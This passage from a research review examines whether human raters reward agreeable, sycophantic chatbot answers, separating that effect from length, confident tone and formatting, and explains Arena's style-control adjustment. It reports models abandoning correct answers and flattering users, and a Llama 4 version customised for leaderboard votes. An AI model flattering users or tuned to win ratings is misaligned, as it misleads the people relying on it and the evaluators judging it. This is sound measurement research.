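But a penalty for disagreement can't easily explain why people preferred Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic assistant to one that neither agreed nor disagreed. Similar shares of people also made the neutral and challenging assistants their first choice, which is surprising if people mainly object to disagreement. However, first choices don't show how much someone dislikes the other options. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are harder to reconcile with a penalty. Their baseline chatbot devoted 38% of its arguments to the other side, and cutting this to 23% didn't improve its ratings. At least in decisions about money and work, people didn't seem to mind hearing opposing arguments.

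The trials also differ in subject and in what they asked people to rate. People may want reassurance after hurting a friend, but they want the right number when working out a tax bill. In the trial of 391 people, the premium appeared large or close to zero for the same conversations, depending on whether people rated esteem support or practical advice. But subject and question can't explain everything. Affirmation also raised ratings of quality and ability in personal conflicts, and Naveed and Fain, with the same topics and questions, found a gain below the default but none above it.

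The best single explanation of the ratings is therefore that they rise with agreeableness but level off near the default. However, only one trial tested assistants both more and less agreeable than the default, and its scale left little room for higher scores. None of the trials compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one on personal advice, where affirmation seems to matter most. If people rated the more sycophantic one higher there, the levelling off would apply only to some topics. A useful test would also keep the information in the replies equal, so that poorer advice couldn't explain a fall in ratings.

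## How far length, confident tone and formatting move ratings by themselves

An agreeing answer may win votes because it is longer, better organised or more confident than its rival, and the conversation trials couldn't rule this out. Other experiments vary these properties without varying agreement, so they suggest how much of an apparent preference for agreement could come from these properties instead.

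### Reversing which answer is longer

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising a clause to favour a client. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers and was instructed to make the analysis excellent, good or intermediate. The lawyers chose the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time. But the answer meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the lawyers may have been rewarding length.

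To test this, the researchers kept each excellent answer and had the model write a longer version of the weaker answer paired with it. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the longer version had about 2,000. Twelve lawyers who had judged the original pairs then judged the new ones.

| Rival | Comparisons | Excellent answer wins when longer | Excellent answer wins when shorter |
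|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall fall is 26.7 percentage points (confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1). Yang and colleagues split the original win rate into two parts:

win rate when longer = 50 + Q + L

win rate when shorter = 50 + Q − L

L is the part of the excellent answer's original advantage that goes with length, and Q is the rest. Half the difference between the win rates gives L = 13.3 points (5.7 to 20.5), and their average minus 50 gives Q = 7.0 points (0.7 to 13.2). Length therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage, and the excellent answer would win about 57% of the time at equal length. The same calculation in log-odds gives 0.56 for length and 0.30 for the rest.

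Yang and colleagues say this doesn't isolate a bias towards length. A longer legal answer may cover more exceptions and contain more useful analysis, so lawyers could have good reasons to prefer it. Writing a new answer to reach a word count may also change its quality in other ways. The split assumes neither happened, and that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it.

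The length gap was also the same in words after the reversal, but smaller in proportion. The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones, which implies that the new rivals were only about one and a half times as long as the excellent answers. If lawyers respond to proportional differences in length, the split understates the part associated with length.

Which answer was longer seems to have mattered more than how much longer it was. In the original comparisons, the higher-quality answer won 64.0% of the time in the quarter with the smallest length gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. The lawyers took a median of less than two minutes per comparison, and Yang and colleagues suggest that they may have saved some time through shortcuts such as favouring the longer text. A regression that gives every extra word the same value would describe that shortcut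 poorly.

A study of agreement could use the same reversal without working out why people like longer answers. Suppose that an agreeing answer wins 60% of votes when it is the longer one and 45% when it is the shorter one. The log-odds are 0.41 and −0.20, and their average, about 0.10, estimates the premium for agreement when length is balanced. Averaging offsets the effect of length because the extra words help the agreeing answer in one case and the disagreeing answer in the other.

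### Extra words that add little

People can also dislike length. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this with two rewrites, as they did for agreeable wording. They had GPT-4o lengthen answers to short questions from Chatbot Arena, telling it to change nothing else, and then shorten them again. The majority of three crowdworkers preferred the longer version only 33.7% of the time, while the reward models preferred it 60.1% of the time.

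Individual votes were less one-sided than these majorities. The reported rate of agreement between raters implies that about 38–43% of individual votes went to the longer version, depending on whether the dissenting raters called a tie or chose the other answer. This puts the longer version at a disadvantage of about 0.3 to 0.5 in log-odds.

The edits may have changed more than length. In a published example, a ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise grows to 41 words. It gains some detail, such as a recommended 30 minutes a day, but also the phrase "muscular fortification" and the hedge "may experience". Raters could have disliked the clumsy wording more than the length.

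The lawyers and the crowdworkers had different tasks, but much of the contrast probably comes from what the extra words added. A second page of legal analysis can be useful, while padding in an answer to a simple question adds reading time and little else. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found a similar pattern in ratings of older models, where quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive.

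Length can also make an answer seem more accurate than it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people explanations of three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty, and asked them to estimate the probability that the model's answer was correct. Longer explanations raised these estimates even when the answers were no more accurate.

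Wu and colleagues varied detail instead of length. Their detailed answers had at least two citations, two facts and two statistics, while the sparse ones had one citation, one fact and at most one statistic. The detailed answers moved participants' beliefs about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position on a 100-point slider than the sparse ones did. This shift can't be converted into an effect on votes, because an answer can change someone's mind without getting a higher rating.

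### Confident and hedged wording

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues gave five language models hidden instructions that changed their tone. One instruction was to sound authoritative and persuasive, as if the model knew the topic well. Another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model were unfamiliar with the topic. Some crowdworkers rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 5, and others marked errors. The researchers checked a subset of the answers for errors themselves.

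| Instruction | Crowdworkers saw a factual error | Researchers saw a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, but the researchers found the most errors there. The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers per instruction, so the differences between their figures could be due to chance. Even so, the crowdworkers missed far more errors in authoritative answers than in cautious ones.

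The cautious answers got the lowest quality ratings, and the authoritative ones scored slightly higher than answers written without a tone instruction. Across the experiment, quality and assertiveness ratings correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that the causation could run either way, since raters may see a good answer as more assertive.

The instructions also changed what the answers contained. When asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious model produced a disclaimer that it didn't know much about that, followed by an explanation of how to make ordinary gin. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the other answers tended to be shorter. The low ratings therefore reflect both the unsure tone and the less helpful content.

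Hosking and colleagues varied complexity in the same way, and more complex answers got slightly higher quality ratings. But in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the majority preferred an answer with added jargon only 20.9% of the time. Technical language may suggest expertise until it becomes hard to follow.

A more recent experiment changed only the words that express certainty. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an AI explanation of a moral verdict about an image and a short text. The hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", the neutral ones "likely" and "suggests", and the confident ones "definitely" and "obvious". The researchers checked that the substitutions didn't change the length of the explanations. Many of the explanations contained a deliberate error.

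Confident wording made participants less likely to report an error. The effect was −0.49 in log-odds compared with neutral wording, which would lower a 50% chance to 38%. But confident wording barely changed how much they trusted the system (0.00 points on a 7-point scale) or how far they accepted its verdict (−0.08), and neither rating differed significantly between the three tones. The experiment could have missed an effect on trust of about 0.3 points, judging by the confidence intervals for its other averages.

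Trust correlated much more strongly with whether participants accepted the verdict (0.82). This fits an agreement premium, but Park and colleagues didn't record participants' own verdicts before showing them the explanation, so some participants may have accepted the verdict because they trusted the system.

Wu and colleagues also varied confidence by adding either hedges, such as "I'm not sure", or emphatic phrases, such as "undoubtedly", to neutral answers. The neutral answers moved beliefs 5.8 points further towards the AI's position than the hedged ones did, and the emphatic answers moved them 3.4 points further than the hedged ones. Only the neutral answers made participants significantly more likely to switch sides. Removing hedges therefore seems to make an answer more persuasive, but adding emphasis to a neutral answer may not.

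*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a similar asymmetry in collected preference data, where human raters tended to reject answers with hedges but showed no preference for answers with emphatic words. Reward models also penalise hedging. Fein and colleagues found that adding uncertainty to correct answers made reward models score a wrong answer higher more often, which lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

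Hedges can have a large effect when they warn people about actual errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a collaborative task by adding hedges to exactly the turns where the AI partner was wrong. People accepted 34% of these turns, compared with 59% of similar turns without hedges, a drop of about 1.0 in log-odds. Acceptance of correct turns, which had no hedges, didn't change significantly. When the AI decided where to hedge, it also hedged some correct turns, and none of the changes were significant.

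However, a rater may value a clear warning even if they decide not to rely on the answer. Hedging can also be polite. The receptive rewrites tested by Isley and colleagues hedged their claims, and people still preferred them to the blunter originals. A correction that begins "I may be missing something, but" could therefore gain votes for politeness and lose them for uncertainty.

### Formatting

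No published experiment appears to have asked people to rate AI answers that differ only in headings, only in lists or only in bold text. In votes from the French arena studied by Zilinskas and colleagues, answers with more bold text won more often, but they also tended to have more lists and more words. Separating a bias towards formatting from a preference for better answers would require an experiment that varies presentation but not content.

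The nearest available test is another part of the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which GPT-4o rewrote answers to be "more structured" without changing anything else. The majority of raters preferred the structured version about as often as the reward models did (89.5% of the time). By the same calculation as for length, about 74–82% of individual votes went to the structured version, an advantage of 1.1 to 1.5 in log-odds.

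This is a large effect, but we can't attribute it to any one feature. The instruction could have added headings, lists and bold text together, and could also have put the points in a better order. The exact difference between the two versions is also unclear, because the paper's list of instructions, probably through a printing error, repeats the instruction for removing agreeable language where it should give the one for removing structure.

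Structure may also help some answers more than others. The questions came from Chatbot Arena, where people often want information that fits into a list. Someone asking whether they were wrong to shout at a friend might find a list with headings cold.

### Comparing the effects with agreement

The table puts the experiments that collected votes on a common scale. Positive figures favour the version with more of the property.

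| Property | Raters | Approximate effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Being the longer answer, with room for more analysis | Lawyers | +0.6 |
| Extra length with an instruction to change nothing else | Crowdworkers | −0.5 to −0.3 |
| More structure | Crowdworkers | +1.1 to +1.5 |
| More agreeable wording | Crowdworkers | About 0 |

The last three rows are the most comparable because they used the same method and the same kind of rater. Structure moved these votes much more than agreeable wording did. But raters' opposing opinions may have cancelled out in the last row, for agreeable wording, and this is less likely to have happened for structure.

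The effect of confidence can't be included in this table. Park and colleagues measured trust, Wu and colleagues measured beliefs, and Steyvers and colleagues measured estimated accuracy. Hosking and colleagues collected quality ratings, but their cautious answers differed from the others in too many ways besides confidence. Converting any of these results into votes would require knowing how much raters value trust, persuasion or apparent accuracy when they choose between answers.

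The direction of each bias depends on which answer has more of the property:

| Difference between the answers | Likely error in the estimated agreement premium |
|---|---|
| The disagreeing answer is longer because it explains its objection | Too low |
| The disagreeing answer is longer because of apologies and repetition | Too high |
| The disagreeing answer sounds unsure | Too high |
| The disagreeing answer hedges politely | Could be either |
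| The agreeing answer has more useful structure | Too high |
| The disagreeing answer has more useful structure | Too low |

These are errors in the direct effect. The total effect should include any hedging or extra length that disagreement causes.

Confident wording can further bias the comparison when the user is wrong. Raters may penalize an agreeing answer less for inaccuracy if it states the user's mistake firmly, because they are less likely to notice the mistake. Comparing that answer with a hedged correction would then attribute to agreement some votes that were due to confident wording.

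Length alone could change the sign of the estimated effect of agreement. Suppose agreement adds 0.2 to an answer's log-odds of winning a vote, so an agreeing answer would win 55% of votes against an otherwise equal disagreeing one. If the disagreeing answer is longer and its extra analysis adds 0.56 to its log-odds, as in the lawyers' comparisons, the agreeing answer wins only 41%. If the extra words are padding that lowers the disagreeing answer's log-odds by 0.4, the agreeing answer wins 65%. An analyst who recorded only word counts would see the same difference in length in both cases.

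These errors affect the earlier experiments to different degrees. Differences in presentation are unlikely to explain PARETO's crossed premium, because both groups of readers saw the same texts. In the trial by Naveed and Fain, the objective assistant's admissions of doubt probably lowered its ratings, which would inflate the apparent reward for agreement. The effect of its shorter replies is harder to predict, because they could have left out either useful detail or padding.

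## Regressions on collected preference data

Researchers can also estimate the agreement premium from existing votes and ratings. They label how the answers to each prompt differ, then estimate how much each difference contributed to people's choices.

### How votes give an agreement coefficient

For each pair of answers, A and B, a feature gets the value 1 if A has more of it, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes a regression:

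log-odds that A wins = α₁ × agreement + α₂ × length + ...

The agreement coefficient, α₁, is the advantage of the more agreeable answer when the other listed features are equal. An example with 1,000 invented pairs, each with one answer more agreeable than the other, can illustrate where it comes from.

| The agreeing answer is | Pairs | It wins | Log-odds | Sum of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 800 | 62% | 0.49 | agreement + length |
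| Shorter | 200 | 48% | −0.08 | agreement − length |

The agreement coefficient is the average of the two log-odds, 0.20, and the length coefficient is half their difference, 0.28. A regression without length would give an agreement coefficient of 0.37, because the agreeing answer wins 59.2% of all pairs.

The 95% confidence interval for the agreement coefficient is wide, from 0.05 to 0.36, mostly because the agreeing answer is shorter in only 200 pairs. In the experiment with lawyers, researchers created such pairs by writing longer rival answers, but a regression can use only the pairs already in the data. Even a precise coefficient equals the agreement premium only if the regression includes every important feature and the labels are accurate.

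### The 2023 regression on HH-RLHF

Sharma and colleagues ran the best-known regression of this kind, on 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 answered 24 questions about each pair, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or funnier. Two of the questions were about which answer agreed better with the person's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", one covering those the person had stated and the other those the person had implied.

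Answers that match a user's stated beliefs usually match their implied beliefs too, so the votes give a better estimate of the two features' combined effect than of their separate effects. The two estimated coefficients had a correlation of about −0.3, the strongest negative correlation between any two features, which means that raising one estimate and lowering the other would fit the votes almost as well. Sharma and colleagues therefore report a combined effect, leaving 23 features in the main results.

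They also gave every coefficient a prior, an assumption, made before seeing the votes, about its likely size. The prior was a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 0.01. It pulls estimates towards zero, by about 0.05 in log-odds for a feature that is unrelated to the others and differs in half of the pairs.

The fitted model predicted 71.3% of votes in a separate set of 1,000 pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (roughly 72%). Single features changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest features, with an effect of at most about 0.24 in log-odds, or 0.29 without the prior's shrinkage.

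The high accuracy doesn't show that the agreement coefficient is right, because listed features can get credit that belongs to a missing one.

The regression didn't include word count. The closest features were GPT-4's judgments of which answer was more concise, more informative or more rigorous, where rigorous included being thorough and exhaustive. Confidence was covered by "authoritative", which GPT-4 was told to associate with a confident or forceful style that might lack nuance, and there was no feature for hedging. "Structured" meant clear and logical organisation, so it didn't necessarily capture headings, lists or bold text. The regression therefore adjusts for GPT-4's impressions of style, and the agreement coefficient may still include some of the effect of length.

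The agreement questions are also worded so that following instructions can count as agreement. If someone asks for a vegetarian recipe, a vegetarian recipe agrees with their stated preferences better than one with chicken, but raters would choose it because it does what was asked. A separate question about relevance should absorb part of this effect, but the agreement coefficient probably still includes some reward for following instructions.

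Sharma and colleagues tested whether the result was stable by leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and by hiding one feature at a time. Matching the user's beliefs remained one of the highest-ranked features, although authoritativeness sometimes ranked higher. Labels from Claude 2 gave similar results. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on one feature or one labelling model, but they don't test whether adding word count as a feature would change it.

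### Preference gaps in three datasets

The preference gaps from Bhattacharjee and colleagues are simpler than regression coefficients and are not adjusted for length, tone or formatting. The table gives the counts behind the gaps, and its last row converts those counts to log-odds, excluding ties.

| The preferred answer was | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
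| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap (more minus less) | 10.6 points | 8.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Advantage of the more agreeable answer, in log-odds | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

HH-RLHF has a larger gap than Chatbot Arena only because it has fewer ties. When the two answers differed in agreeability, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in both datasets.

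The order of the datasets also depends on the grader. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet graded the answers, the gap was 7.1 points in HH-RLHF and 10.2 in Chatbot Arena. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, both gaps were 9.2 points. Community Alignment had the smallest gap with every grader. Any two of the three graders gave the same label, either a tie or the same answer as more agreeable, in only 54% to 61% of answer pairs. Labeling errors this frequent probably make the gaps smaller than they would be with perfect labels.

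The gaps change considerably with the validity and subject of the user's claim, as these selected results show.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | 15.1 | 11.5 | 3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | 14.7 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

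Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters do not favour agreement in general, since many of the positive gaps occur where agreeing is appropriate. The last row supports this for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, but not for Chatbot Arena, where the gap was larger for invalid moral claims than for contested ones.

The gap also varied with whether the user seemed to want criticism. In Chatbot Arena, the gap for valid claims was 21.8 points when the user seemed defensive or wanted validation, and 13.4 when the user invited feedback. When users who invited feedback made invalid claims, the gap was −3.5, meaning they slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

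Comparing two kinds of mistake separates agreement from correctness more directly. Some answers wrongly agree, by failing to challenge a claim that needed correcting, while others wrongly challenge a valid claim. If a is the value of agreement and c the value of correctness, as before, a wrongly agreeing answer has an advantage of a − c over its rival, and a wrongly challenging answer has a disadvantage of a + c. The table applies this to the published counts, again leaving out ties.

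| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly agreeing answer wins | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| Wrongly challenging answer wins | 41% | 26% | 39% |
| Implied value of agreement (a) | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Implied value of correctness (c) | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

These figures are rough. The second row counts only strong challenges, which may also sound harsh, and a dislike of harshness would raise both a and c. This problem affects the first row less. If raters give any weight to correctness, a is at least as large as the log-odds in that row (0.32, 0.21 and 0.02). Agreement therefore seems to have won votes in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena even when agreeing was a mistake, although longer or more confident answers could produce the same pattern.

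### The value of length in PRISM

Chen and colleagues show how large such a style effect can be. They analysed the first round of each PRISM conversation, in which participants rated up to four models' answers to the same prompt. Their regression was:

rating = conversation + model + screen position + β₁ × feature 1 + ... + β₁₂ × feature 12 + error

The conversation term removes everything that the answers to one prompt share, including how generously the participant rates. The model term removes each model's average advantage. The features include the logarithm of the word count, the number of lists and headings, and the use of refusal language.

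Length had the largest coefficient. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation got 5.56 more points (standard error 0.31), even though the models, which date from 2023, had instructions to stay under 50 words. A one-standard-deviation increase in lists and headings added 1.93 points, and the same increase in refusal language subtracted 2.14.

In later rounds, participants compared two answers from the same model, and an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a gain of only 1.84 points (standard error 0.16). One likely reason for the drop is that the model term controls for a model's average quality but not its strengths on particular prompts. A model that is strong on tax, for example, may give both longer and better answers to tax questions. Comparing two answers from one model removes most of this difference. The later rounds also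 came after participants had picked a favourite model, so other explanations are possible.

The same problem could affect the estimated effect of agreement in Chatbot Arena, where the two answers usually come from different models. If agreeing answers in PRISM were half a standard deviation longer than disagreeing ones, length alone would raise their ratings by 2.8 points using the first-round estimate of length's effect, or by 0.9 points using the same-model estimate.

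A single correction for length may also be wrong for many raters. Chen and colleagues estimated that the value people placed on length averaged 0.23 in standardised units, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If these values are normally distributed, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers. Length was also worth 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial topics, where agreement and disagreement are especially likely.

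The study doesn't estimate how much agreement adds to an answer's rating. Its closest features to agreement are a count of phrases such as "great question" and "you are right", and a measure of how similar an answer is to the participant's description of themselves. But an answer can agree with the participant without using any such phrase, and it can resemble their self-description just because it discusses the same subjects.

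### A sycophancy coefficient before and after adjusting for length

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest before-and-after comparison. Two years after the original study, 530 of its participants returned to talk to four unlabelled chatbots. One was a standard version of Meta's Llama, two were trained further on the PRISM ratings, and one had a description of the participant in its instructions. Participants typed an opening message, chose the best of the four replies, continued all four conversations, then rated each from 0 to 100 and ranked them.

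GPT-5.4 scored the chatbot's side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits: sycophancy, specificity, behaving like a friend, and willingness to take a position. Sycophancy meant excessive agreement, undeserved flattery and avoiding disagreement, so its score combines agreement and praise. The regression included all four scores and was run with and without reply length as a variable.

| Outcome | Value of one point of sycophancy, without length | With length |
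|---|---|---|
| Rating of the whole conversation | 2.73 points | 2.25 points |
| Conversation ranked first | 0.27 in log-odds | 0.17 |
| First reply chosen | 0.14 in log-odds | 0.10 |

Adjusting for length lowered the rating coefficient by 18%, and its confidence interval (1.82 to 2.69) stayed well above zero. The coefficients for rankings and choices fell by about a third or more. Because of non-collapsibility, these decreases probably understate how much of the original advantage came from length.

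The first two rows may also exaggerate the effect of sycophancy because users can influence the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues found that when a user became more agreeable and complimentary, the chatbot tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply, so someone who already liked a chatbot could have made it more sycophantic. The choice between first replies avoids this problem because participants had not yet reacted to any of them. It gives the smallest estimate, about 0.10, which would raise a win rate from 50% to about 52.4%.

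The regression also didn't control for accuracy or for which chatbot wrote the replies. The two chatbots trained on PRISM ratings were both more sycophantic and better liked, so the sycophancy coefficient could partly reflect other advantages that weren't measured. Inaccuracy could bias the coefficient downward if participants noticed the errors that sycophancy caused. GPT-5.4 gave very similar scores when it graded 50 of the conversations again, which shows that it was consistent but not that people would agree with its scores.

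### Comparing the estimates

The table puts the estimates based on choices on the same scale.

| Data and study | Who chose | What the estimate compares | Adjusted for length? | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Sharma and colleagues | Crowdworkers acting as the user | An answer that matches the user's beliefs better | Only through labels such as "concise" | Up to 0.24 |
| HH-RLHF, Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Crowdworkers acting as the user | A more agreeable answer | No | 0.35 |
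| Chatbot Arena, Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Users | A more agreeable answer | No | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Annotators in five countries | A more agreeable answer | No | 0.10 |
| PRISM-X first replies, Kirk and colleagues | Users | One more point of sycophancy | Yes | 0.10 |
| PRISM-X rankings, Kirk and colleagues | Users | One more point of sycophancy | Yes | 0.17 |

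The two HH-RLHF estimates differ in the direction expected if other features explain part of the raw advantage. The prior accounts for about 0.05 of the difference. The coding could account for more, because Sharma and colleagues used a random sample, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept only conversations where the user made a claim.

The PRISM-X figures use a smaller unit. Judging by the spread of the scores, two conversations by the same participant typically differed by about 1.4 points. That difference would correspond to about 0.23 in the rankings, close to the upper limit from Sharma and colleagues. The similarity is partly coincidental, because one study measured a broad match with the user's preferences and the other measured excessive agreement and flattery.

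Chatbot Arena users and HH-RLHF crowdworkers favoured the more agreeable answer almost equally overall, although users might be expected to reward agreement more because they judge answers to their own questions. The two groups differed on invalid claims about morals and relationships, where the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points among users and 3.4 among crowdworkers. Users may be defending something they did or believe, while crowdworkers have nothing at stake. But the prompts and models also differed, so these datasets can't isolate the effect of the rater's role.

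The instructions given to annotators plausibly explain Community Alignment's small gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that its annotators may have judged answers with values in mind, whereas Arena voters picked whatever they liked. The gap was only 0.7 points among the English conversations, so language doesn't explain the difference. The mix of subjects can't explain all of it either, since the gap was also smaller within each kind of claim in the earlier table. An experiment that gave raters the same pairs but different instructions would show how much the instructions matter.

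### Whether the premium makes models sycophantic

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that training on people's votes, though it could make chatbots more sycophantic, is not the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The stages include pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text; supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers; and preference training, in which it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

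The table shows sycophancy scores immediately before and after preference training. In the first test, the user challenges the model's correct answers. In the second, the user gives a view and then asks for the model's. The third test uses the ELEPHANT codes for validation, indirectness and framing.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
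| Sides with the user's opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Social sycophancy | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Averaged over all nine, the change was only about 0.3 points. Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues also found that the datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy inside the models were used for supervised fine-tuning, though they caution that this doesn't prove the data caused the behaviour. They conclude that developers' choices of training data may matter more than users' preferences.

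This result is about the effects of the agreement premium, and people's votes could still contain one. A model that already agrees most of the time has little room to change. In the idealised training described at the start, the same advantage that raised an agreement rate from 30% to 34% would raise a rate of 92% to only 93.4%. Preference labels may also reward accuracy enough to offset the reward for agreement. Developers sometimes get the labels from AI judges, and the results of training on those labels are weak evidence about human raters.

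Other experiments show that training on preferences can add to existing sycophancy. When Kirk and colleagues trained Llama on the PRISM ratings, its sycophancy score rose by 0.50 on the 10-point scale. Its replies also became longer, and a grader may find more sycophancy in longer conversations. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues observed that some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. They argued that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it, but it remained.

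AI judges can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from judges that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the judges emphasised the opposite values. The researchers chose values likely to favour agreement, so the 3-point difference doesn't show how much ordinary AI judges contribute to inappropriate agreement.

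## Leaderboards that adjust votes for style

Public chatbot leaderboards fit almost the same regression to votes, but they use it to remove the effect of features such as length from each model's score. All the leaderboards below adjust for length and most also adjust for formatting, but none adjusts for agreement.

### How votes become scores

The best-known of these leaderboards is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and the site then reveals the models' names.

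The visitor can then continue the conversation with a new pair of models, both of which receive the winning answer. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, reports that about 70% of votes were the first in their conversation. The rest are harder to use in a study of agreement, because if an answer won by agreeing with the user, both of the next models build on it.

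Arena discards some votes before computing scores. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, removing repeats of very common prompts cuts about 10% of votes, and removing prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity cuts less than 4%. Another filter removes users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

The remaining votes go into a Bradley-Terry model in which the scores belong to models, not to single answers:

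P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B)

Here β_A is the strength of the model that wrote answer A. Leaderboards usually rescale these strengths so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A model with a 100-point lead then wins 64% of votes against the other model. If voters like long answers and a model writes long ones, its β includes that advantage.

### The style-control equation

LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced style control on August 28, 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how it works. They counted the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), headers, bold passages and lists in each answer. For each feature, they then computed:

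relative difference = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

Dividing the difference by the sum makes 20 extra tokens count for more when the answers are short. The relative difference between 40 and 20 tokens is 0.33, while between 520 and 500 it is 0.02. For formatting, if one answer has no headers, the relative difference is 1 whether the other has one header or ten.

The next step rescales each relative difference so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation across all battles. The rescaled differences, z, go into the equation with a coefficient for each feature:

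P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁ × z_length + γ₂ × z_headers + γ₃ × z_bold + γ₄ × z_lists)

The regression estimates every β and γ together. Because each model has its own β, the γs come largely from how votes shift when the same models' answers differ more or less in style. A model's β is then its predicted strength in a battle where the two answers have equal amounts of all four features.

### One battle by hand

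In the example at the start, answer A favours the four-day week in 300 words and answer B opposes it in 120. Using words in place of tokens, the relative difference in length is (300 − 120) / (300 + 120), or 0.43. Suppose that this is also the standard deviation across all battles (an invented figure), so that z_length is 1. A 2025 fit of Arena's votes gives a length coefficient of 0.2381. If the two models are equally strong and the answers don't differ in formatting:

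P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2381)) = 1 / 1.788 = 55.9%

So A should win about 56% of such battles through length alone, and a 56% win rate is no evidence of an advantage beyond length. If the standard deviation were 0.3, the same two answers would be 1.43 standard deviations apart, and A would win 58.4% of battles.

The same fit gives coefficients of 0.0290 for headers, 0.0201 for lists and 0.0135 for bold text. If A also had one standard deviation more of each, the total would rise to 0.30 and A's expected share of votes to 57.5%. The length coefficient of 0.2381 equals 41 points on the leaderboard's scale, so a model whose answers were always one standard deviation longer than its rivals' would gain roughly that much from length on an unadjusted ranking.

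### What the first adjustment changed

In August 2024, the adjustment dropped GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and substantially raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. On the hardest prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Li and colleagues found that length mattered far more than any of the formatting features.

They also warned that the adjustment could take away deserved credit, because answers with step-by-step reasoning are longer and may be correct more often. They planned randomised trials to test this.

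Arena's length coefficient has been fairly stable. *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a separate voting site with a similar method, reports Arena's 2024 coefficient as 0.249, close to the later 0.2381. Votes on the separate site gave coefficients of 0.17 in one stage and 0.39 in another, equivalent to winning 54% and 60% of votes. Both 95% intervals are wide, and the one for 0.17 includes zero.

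### Llama 4 and the adjustment for tone

Attention turned to tone in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. The version that had done well on the leaderboard was experimental and differed from the one people could download. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes LMArena's statement that the experimental version was a model customised for human preference. An unadjusted ranking published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source software, places this version ninth in the votes from April to July 2025.

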